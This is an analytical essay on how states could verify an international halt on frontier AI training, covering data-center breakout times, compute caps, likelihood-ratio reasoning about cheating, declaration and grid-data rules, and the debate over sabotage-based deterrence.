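How worrying a new site is depends on how far along construction is, and analysts can tell most of the stages apart in satellite images. The times in the table assume that the builder has not yet started a training run and will hurry once it decides to start one.

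| Stage | Signs visible from outside | Time before a run could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Land and shell | cleared ground, steel, a roof, no chillers | about five months after the roof, or years if the site lacks power |
| Power and cooling, no chips | substation, chillers and generators in place, but still fans and no vapor | one to six months, if the builder can get chips |
| Full halls running inference | turning fans, vapor, warm chillers, a heavy load | days |
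| Full halls standing idle | the same as powered halls without chips | days |

Epoch AI assumes by default that a data center starts operating 150 days, or about five months, after its roof is finished, and postpones its estimate if the cooling or power equipment is late. Cleared land and empty shells reveal little about intent because plans often change at this stage. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers" whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. A rival that treated requests for grid power as preparations for a race would often be reacting to projects that never happen.

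A hall with power and cooling but no chips is a more serious sign because it could be ready within months. It is also cheap to hold in reserve. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $12 billion going to the building, land and utility works and $26 billion to the servers and networks. Since chips improve every year, a state preparing for the end of a halt could save money by building the halls early and buying the chips late. But a developer waiting for a delayed chip shipment would also have empty halls. According to Everlyn and colleagues, China has many empty halls despite a shortage of AI capacity because its data-center industry grew up serving small customers and overbuilt.

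Analysts could learn more by comparing the capacity of the halls with the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At Horinger's efficiency, those chips would use about 1.8 GW of IT power. If satellite images showed China adding 5 GW of dense cooling in a year, Beijing would be expecting far more chips than Huawei makes, or building for later use. Huawei's limited production also makes empty Chinese halls a smaller threat than they look. Filling a site to the capacity of Colossus 2 would take about 15 months of Huawei's entire output, unless the government had stockpiled chips or smuggled them in.

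Data centers full of chips running inference have the shortest breakout time and look the most innocent. Customers pay for the chips, so keeping them ready costs the operator nothing, and a government can have a reserve without planning one. Evidence about demand would help. If a company doubled its inference capacity while its number of users stayed flat, the rival could ask what the new chips were for, though they might be running agents whose work outsiders don't see.

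Halls full of idle chips are the most expensive to keep, because $26 billion of equipment per gigawatt is losing value unused. If the halt required the chips to be off, idleness would show compliance. Otherwise it would need an explanation, which may be harmless. If ChinaTalk is even roughly right that only a fifth of China's AI chips are working at any moment, idle machines are normal there. From orbit, a hall full of idle chips looks the same as one that has power but no chips, because the chillers are cold and the fans are still in both. A government would need an inspector to find out whether the chips were installed, and so whether its rival was days or months from a training run.

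### The case for letting a rival build

A state that stockpiles computing capacity during a training halt complies with the letter of the agreement, and it may need the capacity. China Mobile's chairman said in November that the company would spend more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on computing power in 2027. Governments that sign such an agreement also want insurance in case the other side cheats.

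Data centers kept as insurance can also help deter cheating, because a government that had dismantled its own could respond only weakly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Each is tempted to advance in secret, and each is deterred partly because the other would restart its own program if it found out. In Gan's main example, where a country can restart immediately, both countries find the pause worth its monitoring costs until month 18.9. A one-month restart delay moves that date to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

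But in the same model, the longer a pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up, because computing capacity keeps growing. In Gan's calibration, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying the leader. Copying helps less as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. While both countries observe the pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that began to cheat after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. An alarm ten months after the cheating began would therefore be in time if the cheating started at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it started a year later.

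The shorter window means both countries have to spend more on monitoring, until the pause is no longer worth the cost. If computing power doubled every three months, the pause would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Gan's dates depend on invented national payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides two of the main ones. The direction of the effect is more solid, because it follows from computing power growing while AI models stay the same. In Gan's model, the follower's window would not shrink at all if research capacity stayed constant. The results therefore favor keeping the same number of chips installed and ready.

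Others worry more about what happens when the halt ends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would build up for years under the deal. It estimates that the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors would go 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. The plan's rules on software would make a collapse worse. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would ban those it judged too dangerous to use. A defector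 could adopt all the banned algorithms at once.

These multiples depend on how far AI can speed up its own development, which nobody has measured at that scale. Still, a pause that lets capacity accumulate probably delays development by less than its full length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of a lab that pauses, because the lab's computing power grows while it waits. If faster development is disproportionately more dangerous, catching up afterwards could cancel some of the safety gained during the pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a badly designed pause could leave the world worse off for this reason, but still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none.

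### Nuclear latency

Arms-control specialists call a similar condition nuclear latency. A latent state has no nuclear weapon but could make one quickly, because it has the material, the machinery and the expertise. Japan, the usual example, belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits inspectors. Without breaking the treaty, it holds several tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian power program, enough for many hundreds of bombs.

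Inspectors deal with latency by matching their schedule to breakout time. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year, because low-enriched uranium takes much longer to turn into a weapon. By the same reasoning, inspectors would need to check Horinger every few months and Colossus 2 at least weekly under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to monitor both continuously.

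The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further and capped capacity. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and stored the rest under the IAEA's watch. It also limited its stock of enriched uranium. American officials estimated these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its program again, and by July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken estimated the time at one or two weeks.

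Latent capacity is harder to manage in computing than in uranium enrichment. Giving up two-thirds of its AI chips would deprive a country of services that its companies and citizens use every day, while giving up the same share of its centrifuges would do its economy little harm. Rivals would also have less time to respond, because a state with enough enriched uranium for a bomb still has to build one, whereas a newly trained model could be in use within weeks or sooner.

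### Caps on total capacity

If a country could pool all its chips, a cap that gave a full year's warning under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to be about 46,000 H100s, which could finish such a run in a year, as calculated earlier. That is little more than half of Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China alone had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China would therefore have to give up about 98 percent of its chips, and the United States a larger share, whereas Iran gave up two-thirds of its centrifuges.

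A freeze at current levels is more realistic, but it would only stop breakout time from getting shorter. It might suit China better than a halt that left construction alone. Nvidia will produce chips equivalent to about 23 million H100s in 2026, roughly 26 times Huawei's output, and although it sells them worldwide, American companies buy a large share. If both countries built freely during a halt, the American lead in computing power would probably widen, and China would have more to fear if the halt collapsed.

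The parties would also have to decide whether to cap megawatts or FLOP per second. Satellites can check a site's power better than its chips, but a cap in megawatts would let each side replace old chips with better ones. If work per watt improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, then after three years a site like Colossus 2 that kept its 946 MW would need less than four days instead of 15. A cap in FLOP per second would avoid this but would require inspectors to check the chips. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines such a measure for inference, based on the speed of the cluster running the model, alongside its limit on training.

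Negotiators could instead limit the size of each site. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 167 days for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves time for a response. But a state could link a dozen such sites and finish the run in about 20 days, even if splitting it cut their combined speed by 30 percent.

Storing chips under seal, as Iran stored its centrifuges, would lengthen breakout time without destroying anything. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building at Horinger with servers, so a state with its chips in storage might need about that long before it could begin a training run. That would give other states far more notice than the few days it takes to switch chips from inference to training. The owners would lose the income from the chips, and a government that kept to the halt would also need three months to respond to one that cheated. Storage would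 probably work best for chips that arrive after the halt begins, because no one would be using them yet.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a gentler way to control new chips. A compute reserve, possibly run by several countries, would buy chips and resell them or rent them out, releasing less computing power when governments wanted AI to slow down. During those periods, it could still recover some of its costs by renting out chips for work that did not speed up AI development. The paper acknowledges that total capacity would continue to grow and that the reserve would not affect chips already in use. The reserve would therefore not change the 15 days at Colossus 2.

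### Ending a halt in stages

If both sides want an orderly end to a halt, agreeing on it in advance makes it easier to manage. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that if a halt had a fixed expiry date, developers who expected no renewal could spend its last months preparing to race. Finke envisages raising the training limit in steps. If the limit rose from 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Colossus 2 would need about 45 days to use the new allowance, and inspectors could stay in place between steps. The stockpile would still exist, but its owner could not use all of it at once.

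Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving the agreement early. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data center so far, and assumes that a country outside the agreement has obtained chips and is just starting to build. Four months is reasonable for that threat, but not for a member whose data centers are already full of chips. If such a member stopped complying when it gave notice, it could complete eight training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at a site like Colossus 2 within the four months.

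No hardware cap would hold breakout time steady if software kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, as assumed earlier, then after two years Horinger could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model in about 23 days without adding chips. At the slower pace that Rahman assumes under a strict halt, it would need about 92 days. Tight hardware limits might not slow research on algorithms much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power developers used for past algorithmic advances and found that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them.

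## How strongly a new data center points to cheating

A large data center that a rival finishes during a halt is weak evidence of cheating. The rival could have built it to serve customers, as insurance in case the halt ends, or for a forbidden training run, and it would look much the same in each case. At present, a government would nearly always see such a site even if its rival were complying.

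### How much a complying country would build

Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by 2030. The IEA put 2025 consumption at 485 TWh in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The increase equals a continuous load of about 59 GW. A one-year training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s needs about 56 MW of IT power, or some 78 MW with a generous allowance for cooling, so the expected growth could power more than 700 such runs at once.

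Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, projects that the electricity use of AI data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, while that of conventional ones will rise about 40 percent. Applied to the IEA's totals, those rates imply that AI will account for roughly three quarters of the increase.

Kauf counts 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives a total of 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, an average of more than 500 MW each. The IEA, which tracks such sites by satellite, found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a site that broke the record on the day the halt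 was signed would have less than a fifth of the record holder's power two years later, so an analyst can't treat a site of that size as suspiciously large for long.

China has been building data centers under a state program that predates the chatbot boom. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for an Estonian defense think tank, traces the program, "Eastern Data, Western Compute," from planning papers in 2020 to its launch in February 2022. It was meant to process data from the crowded east in the west, where renewable power is plentiful and the air is cooler. Beijing already had similar projects to move water, electricity and gas across the country. The program has eight hubs and ten data-center clusters, including one at Horinger. By 2023 China had 633 data centers that it classed as large or hyperscale. Hanso reports that the program's computers are used for tasks such as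 checking the hygiene of street vendors who sell rice noodles in Changsha, though he adds that the armed forces might use them too.

According to Hanso, the location of a Chinese data center may follow from a map that Beijing drew up years ago, so a new hall in one of the map's ten clusters should surprise an American analyst very little. Hanso also notes that a 2021 government plan aimed to have 60 percent of racks in use, so planners would have accepted many empty ones.

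In China, new power lines are even weaker evidence of cheating than new data halls. Tian and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China added more than three times France's entire generating capacity in 2025 and aims to add another 1,500 GW by 2030, an average of 300 GW a year. A one-gigawatt campus would take up about a third of one percent of a year's additions, or somewhat more, since two-thirds of the new capacity is planned to be renewable and wind and solar plants seldom run at full capacity.

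These forecasts assume a world without a halt. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) attributes the 1,000 TWh figure to the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' stated plans, and no government has said it will stop training. Some construction would continue during a halt, to serve users of existing models. The IEA reports that large AI providers tripled their active users in a year, and that newer kinds of tasks, such as those agents do, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. But investors are also funding models that don't exist yet, and the IEA warns that construction depends on the returns they expect. If a halt drove those investors away, continued building would be stronger evidence of cheating with each year that passed.

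### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is secretly breaking the halt, and then sees a sign of some kind. To revise that figure it needs two percentages. One is how often it would see the sign if the rival were cheating, and the other is how often it would see the sign if the rival were complying. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information, however alarming it looks. The rule for updating is simplest in odds:

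odds of cheating after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, the odds are 1 to 9. Seeing a new data center multiplies those odds by a ratio: the probability of seeing it if the rival is cheating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is not. If the government would see an ordinary new data center in 90 percent of cheating cases and 80 percent of innocent ones, the ratio is 1.125, the odds become 1.125 to 9, and the chance of cheating rises to 11 percent. If it would see a large site that the rival was supposed to declare and did not in 40 percent of cheating cases and 2 percent of innocent ones, the ratio is 20, the odds become 20 to 9, and the chance rises to 69 percent.

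Counting cases may make the result easier to believe. The table imagines 1,000 halts, in 100 of which the rival cheats.

| Sign | Seen among 100 cheating rivals | Seen among 900 complying rivals | Share of sightings that mean cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary new site | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| An undeclared large site | 40 | 18 | 69% |

Rivals that cheat are more than twice as likely to be seen with an ordinary site as with an undeclared one. But an ordinary site is weaker evidence of cheating, because so many rivals that comply have one too.

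All these percentages are invented, because no one has ever run a training halt that could supply real ones, and changing some of them changes the answer a lot. If complying governments forgot to declare large sites in 10 percent of cases instead of 2, an undeclared site would raise suspicion from 10 percent to only 31. The starting suspicion matters too. With the original 2 percent, finding an undeclared site would raise a 1 percent suspicion to 17 percent and a 30 percent suspicion to 90. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence, reason correctly and disagree about whether the rival had broken the halt. Plausible changes matter less for an ordinary site. Even if a halt scared off investors and only 40 percent of complying rivals opened a large new site, finding one would raise suspicion from 10 percent to just 20.

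Failing to find a sign of cheating is usually weak evidence against it. In this example, a government that searches for undeclared sites and finds none should lower its estimate of the chance of cheating only from 10 percent to about 6 percent, because most cheaters either never build such a site or go undetected.

A government could also overestimate the chance of cheating by treating signs with a common cause as independent evidence. Once an analyst knows that China is building ten clusters, or that Amazon is expanding, the twentieth hall is no more surprising than the second and should hardly change the estimate. If ordinary new sites were independent evidence, five of them would raise the estimated chance of cheating to 17 percent, and about 25 would raise it as far as one undeclared site does. A country would then look guilty simply for carrying out a national building program.

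### How the rules of a halt change the percentages

An undeclared site is a strong sign of cheating only if the halt required the rival to declare it. Without that requirement, it would be an ordinary data center and belong in the top row of the table.

A duty to declare would lead most honest governments to register their sites, which would cut the share of complying rivals with an unregistered large site from about 80 percent to a few percent. The drawback is that a cheat that can train inside a registered site has no need for a hidden one. The 40 percent in the example has to cover both the chance that a cheat would build an undeclared site and the chance that its rival would find it. The chance of finding it is probably lower for Washington than for Beijing, because outsiders know much less about where China's computing power is.

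The 2 percent would be hard to achieve. A register of all 633 sites that China had in 2023 would have a 2 percent chance of accidentally omitting at least one only if the chance of missing each site were about 1 in 31,000, and few government offices are that careful. If the duty covered only the 50 largest sites, the chance of missing each one could be as high as 1 in 2,500, which is still demanding. Negotiators could help by allowing a period in which a government may correct its list without penalty, provided that it lets inspectors into any site it adds. A government that had made a clerical mistake would have good reason to use this period.

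#### An agreed baseline

Analysts often discover a site long after its owner built it. Epoch AI's catalog tripled its coverage in about a year partly because its researchers found and measured sites that already existed. Without a list of what existed when the halt began, a newly discovered hall can look newly built. A baseline would record every large site at signing, with its coordinates, power connection and number of cooling units. It would lower the innocent percentage and make it easier to spot an old hall whose cooling doubled after the signing.

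Outsiders could not draw up the list by themselves. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* identified 403 American sites and checked them against satellite images, but its sample accounted for only an estimated 56 to 82 percent of the electricity that such sites use, even though most of the relevant documents in the United States are public. The two governments would have to supply the lists and check each other's.

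Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and where they were kept, and inspectors checked the lists against the sites in the summer of 1988. A dispute still arose in 1990, when it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, which Moscow had not mentioned. Soviet officials said they had handed the missiles over before the treaty was signed, but American officials accused them of bad faith. A data center that a Chinese company had leased to a third country just before a halt could cause a similar dispute, so the baseline list of data centers should specify whether sites abroad count.

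#### Size limits

A ceiling on the size of any one site would make an oversized site a strong sign of cheating, because a complying government would stay below it. Most cheating governments would stay below it too, so the absence of an oversized site would reveal little. Suppose an oversized site turned up in 10 percent of cheating cases and 1 percent of innocent ones. If the initial probability of cheating were 10 percent, finding such a site would raise it to 53 percent, but finding none would lower it only to 9 percent. A ceiling is more useful for lengthening breakout time than for detecting cheating.

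A minimum size for declarations involves a different tradeoff. The typical hyperscale site in the American study could draw 36 MW, so a 20 MW threshold would put most of the 403 sites on the register, with all the opportunities for error they bring. A 100 MW threshold would make the register much shorter, but a site below it could still finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run within a year. The higher threshold would therefore remove a useful clue along with the false alarms.

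#### Shared grid data

A government with electricity readings for each declared site could check the load against the declared equipment. A load well below the declared figure would be almost no evidence of cheating. The IEA notes that operators often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first and then fill their halls gradually, so complying countries would show many such gaps. A load above the declared figure would be much rarer in complying countries. If it occurred in 15 percent of cheating cases and 1 percent of innocent ones, it would raise the estimated probability of cheating to 63 percent.

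National electricity totals would be too coarse to reveal a single training run. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,200 GW. A year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 78 MW, roughly one part in 15,000 of that. Detecting it would require readings from individual sites or substations, which few governments publish. By the IEA's count, policies on open electricity data cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

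Grid readings would also reveal more of China's data-center load than of America's. American developers, tired of waiting for grid connections, have proposed or begun 47 GW of gas plants at their own sites. The IEA doubts that all of it will be built and expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. China has less need of such plants. If the two countries exchanged grid readings, Beijing could therefore reasonably ask for the fuel or output records of private generators as well.

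#### Advance notice of new connections

Governments could also promise to report each large power connection at least a year before switching it on. Honest developers would lose little, because they must plan that far ahead anyway. Tian and Wen cite an IEA estimate that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Large unannounced connections would then be rare among complying countries, except where a developer had hurried, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis and Mississippi. A cheating country could give notice and describe the project as a cloud site, but its rival would still learn where to point its satellites and could start asking questions while the hall was empty.

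Much depends on when the duty to notify begins. If it began with the request for power, many of the notices would be for projects that never get built. According to the IEA's satellite data, only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. A duty that began when work started on the ground would produce fewer and better notices but give less warning.

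### Acting too soon and acting too late

How suspicious a government should be before it responds depends on what each mistake would cost. It can respond to a rival that was complying all along, or it can ignore a rival that was cheating. The chance of cheating at which the two risks balance is

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed breach)

If a false alarm and a missed breach were equally bad, a government should act once it thought cheating more likely than not. In the example, it would act on the undeclared site, at 69 percent, but not on the ordinary one, at 11 percent. If a false alarm were three times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold would be 75 percent, and the government would not act on either site. If a missed breach were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 10 percent, which was the government's suspicion before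 it saw any evidence. Such a government would be ready to leave the halt on the day it signed, and probably should not sign.

People disagree mostly about how harmful a false alarm and a missed breach would be. Ending a halt over a false alarm destroys a working agreement, restarts the race and makes the next agreement harder to reach, because the wrongly accused country will remember the accusation. People who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous consider this very harmful, but they also have the most to fear from a missed breach, since the secret training run could produce the system they want to prevent. Others worry mainly about the balance of power, and for them a missed breach means losing the lead.

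The formula gives a separate threshold for each kind of response. Leaving the halt over a false alarm does a lot of harm, while a mistaken request for an inspection wastes some money, gives up some secrecy and irritates a few officials. If the harm from a mistaken request were a twentieth of the harm from a missed breach, the threshold for requesting an inspection would be below 5 percent. A government that put the chance of cheating at 10 percent should then want inspections even where it has seen nothing odd. In practice it would have a limited number of inspections, and signs such as an unannounced substation would help it choose where to use them. A refusal would be a further, though weak, sign of cheating.

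### Sabotage as a response

The harm is greatest when a state responds to a sign by attacking. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe such a system in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI, and that each could prevent it by sabotage. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with espionage and covert tampering, move on to overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and bomb the data center as a last resort, though they think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

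The proposal does not depend on a halt but could operate alongside one, since a government that believed its rival had broken an agreement would have both a motive and an excuse for sabotage. A false alarm could then lead to an attack as well as end the halt. If the chance of cheating is 69 percent, a state that attacked the undeclared site would have a 31 percent chance of attacking a country that had only made a paperwork error. Under the proposal, governments would make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack, so that nobody strikes a data center that serves ordinary users. Data centers would also be built far from cities. It is not clear that American developers are following this advice, since Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI sites under construction were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. A bomb dropped on a site 65 km away would miss the city, but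 an attack on a shared power supply could still affect its residents. The IEA reports that combatants have already targeted some data centers in conflict zones.

Critics have focused on what would trigger the sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to how close a rival is to a breakthrough. A better algorithm might need little new hardware, so a state could miss a real threat. It could also mistake ordinary expansion for a threat and attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI, who worked on its draft agreement, objects to the proposed trigger, the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. He thinks it is too unclear to serve as a red line and could come too late for a response.

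Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly drawn red lines, and that states can learn about a rival's AI projects through espionage as well as by watching buildings. The point about espionage has some force, because a message between two engineers about a secret run could have a far higher likelihood ratio than any photograph. But it is more persuasive for the present American industry, with its rival companies and talkative staff, than for a government project whose organizers know that discovery might mean sabotage.

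Deterrence depends on the difference between the risk a government runs by cheating and the risk it runs by complying, so it can work under uncertainty only if that difference is large enough. The two percentages in the examples measure these risks. If Washington attacked whenever it found an undeclared large site, cheating would raise Beijing's risk of attack from 2 percent to 40 percent. If Washington attacked every large new site, cheating would raise the risk only from 80 percent to 90 percent, and Beijing would have very little reason to comply.
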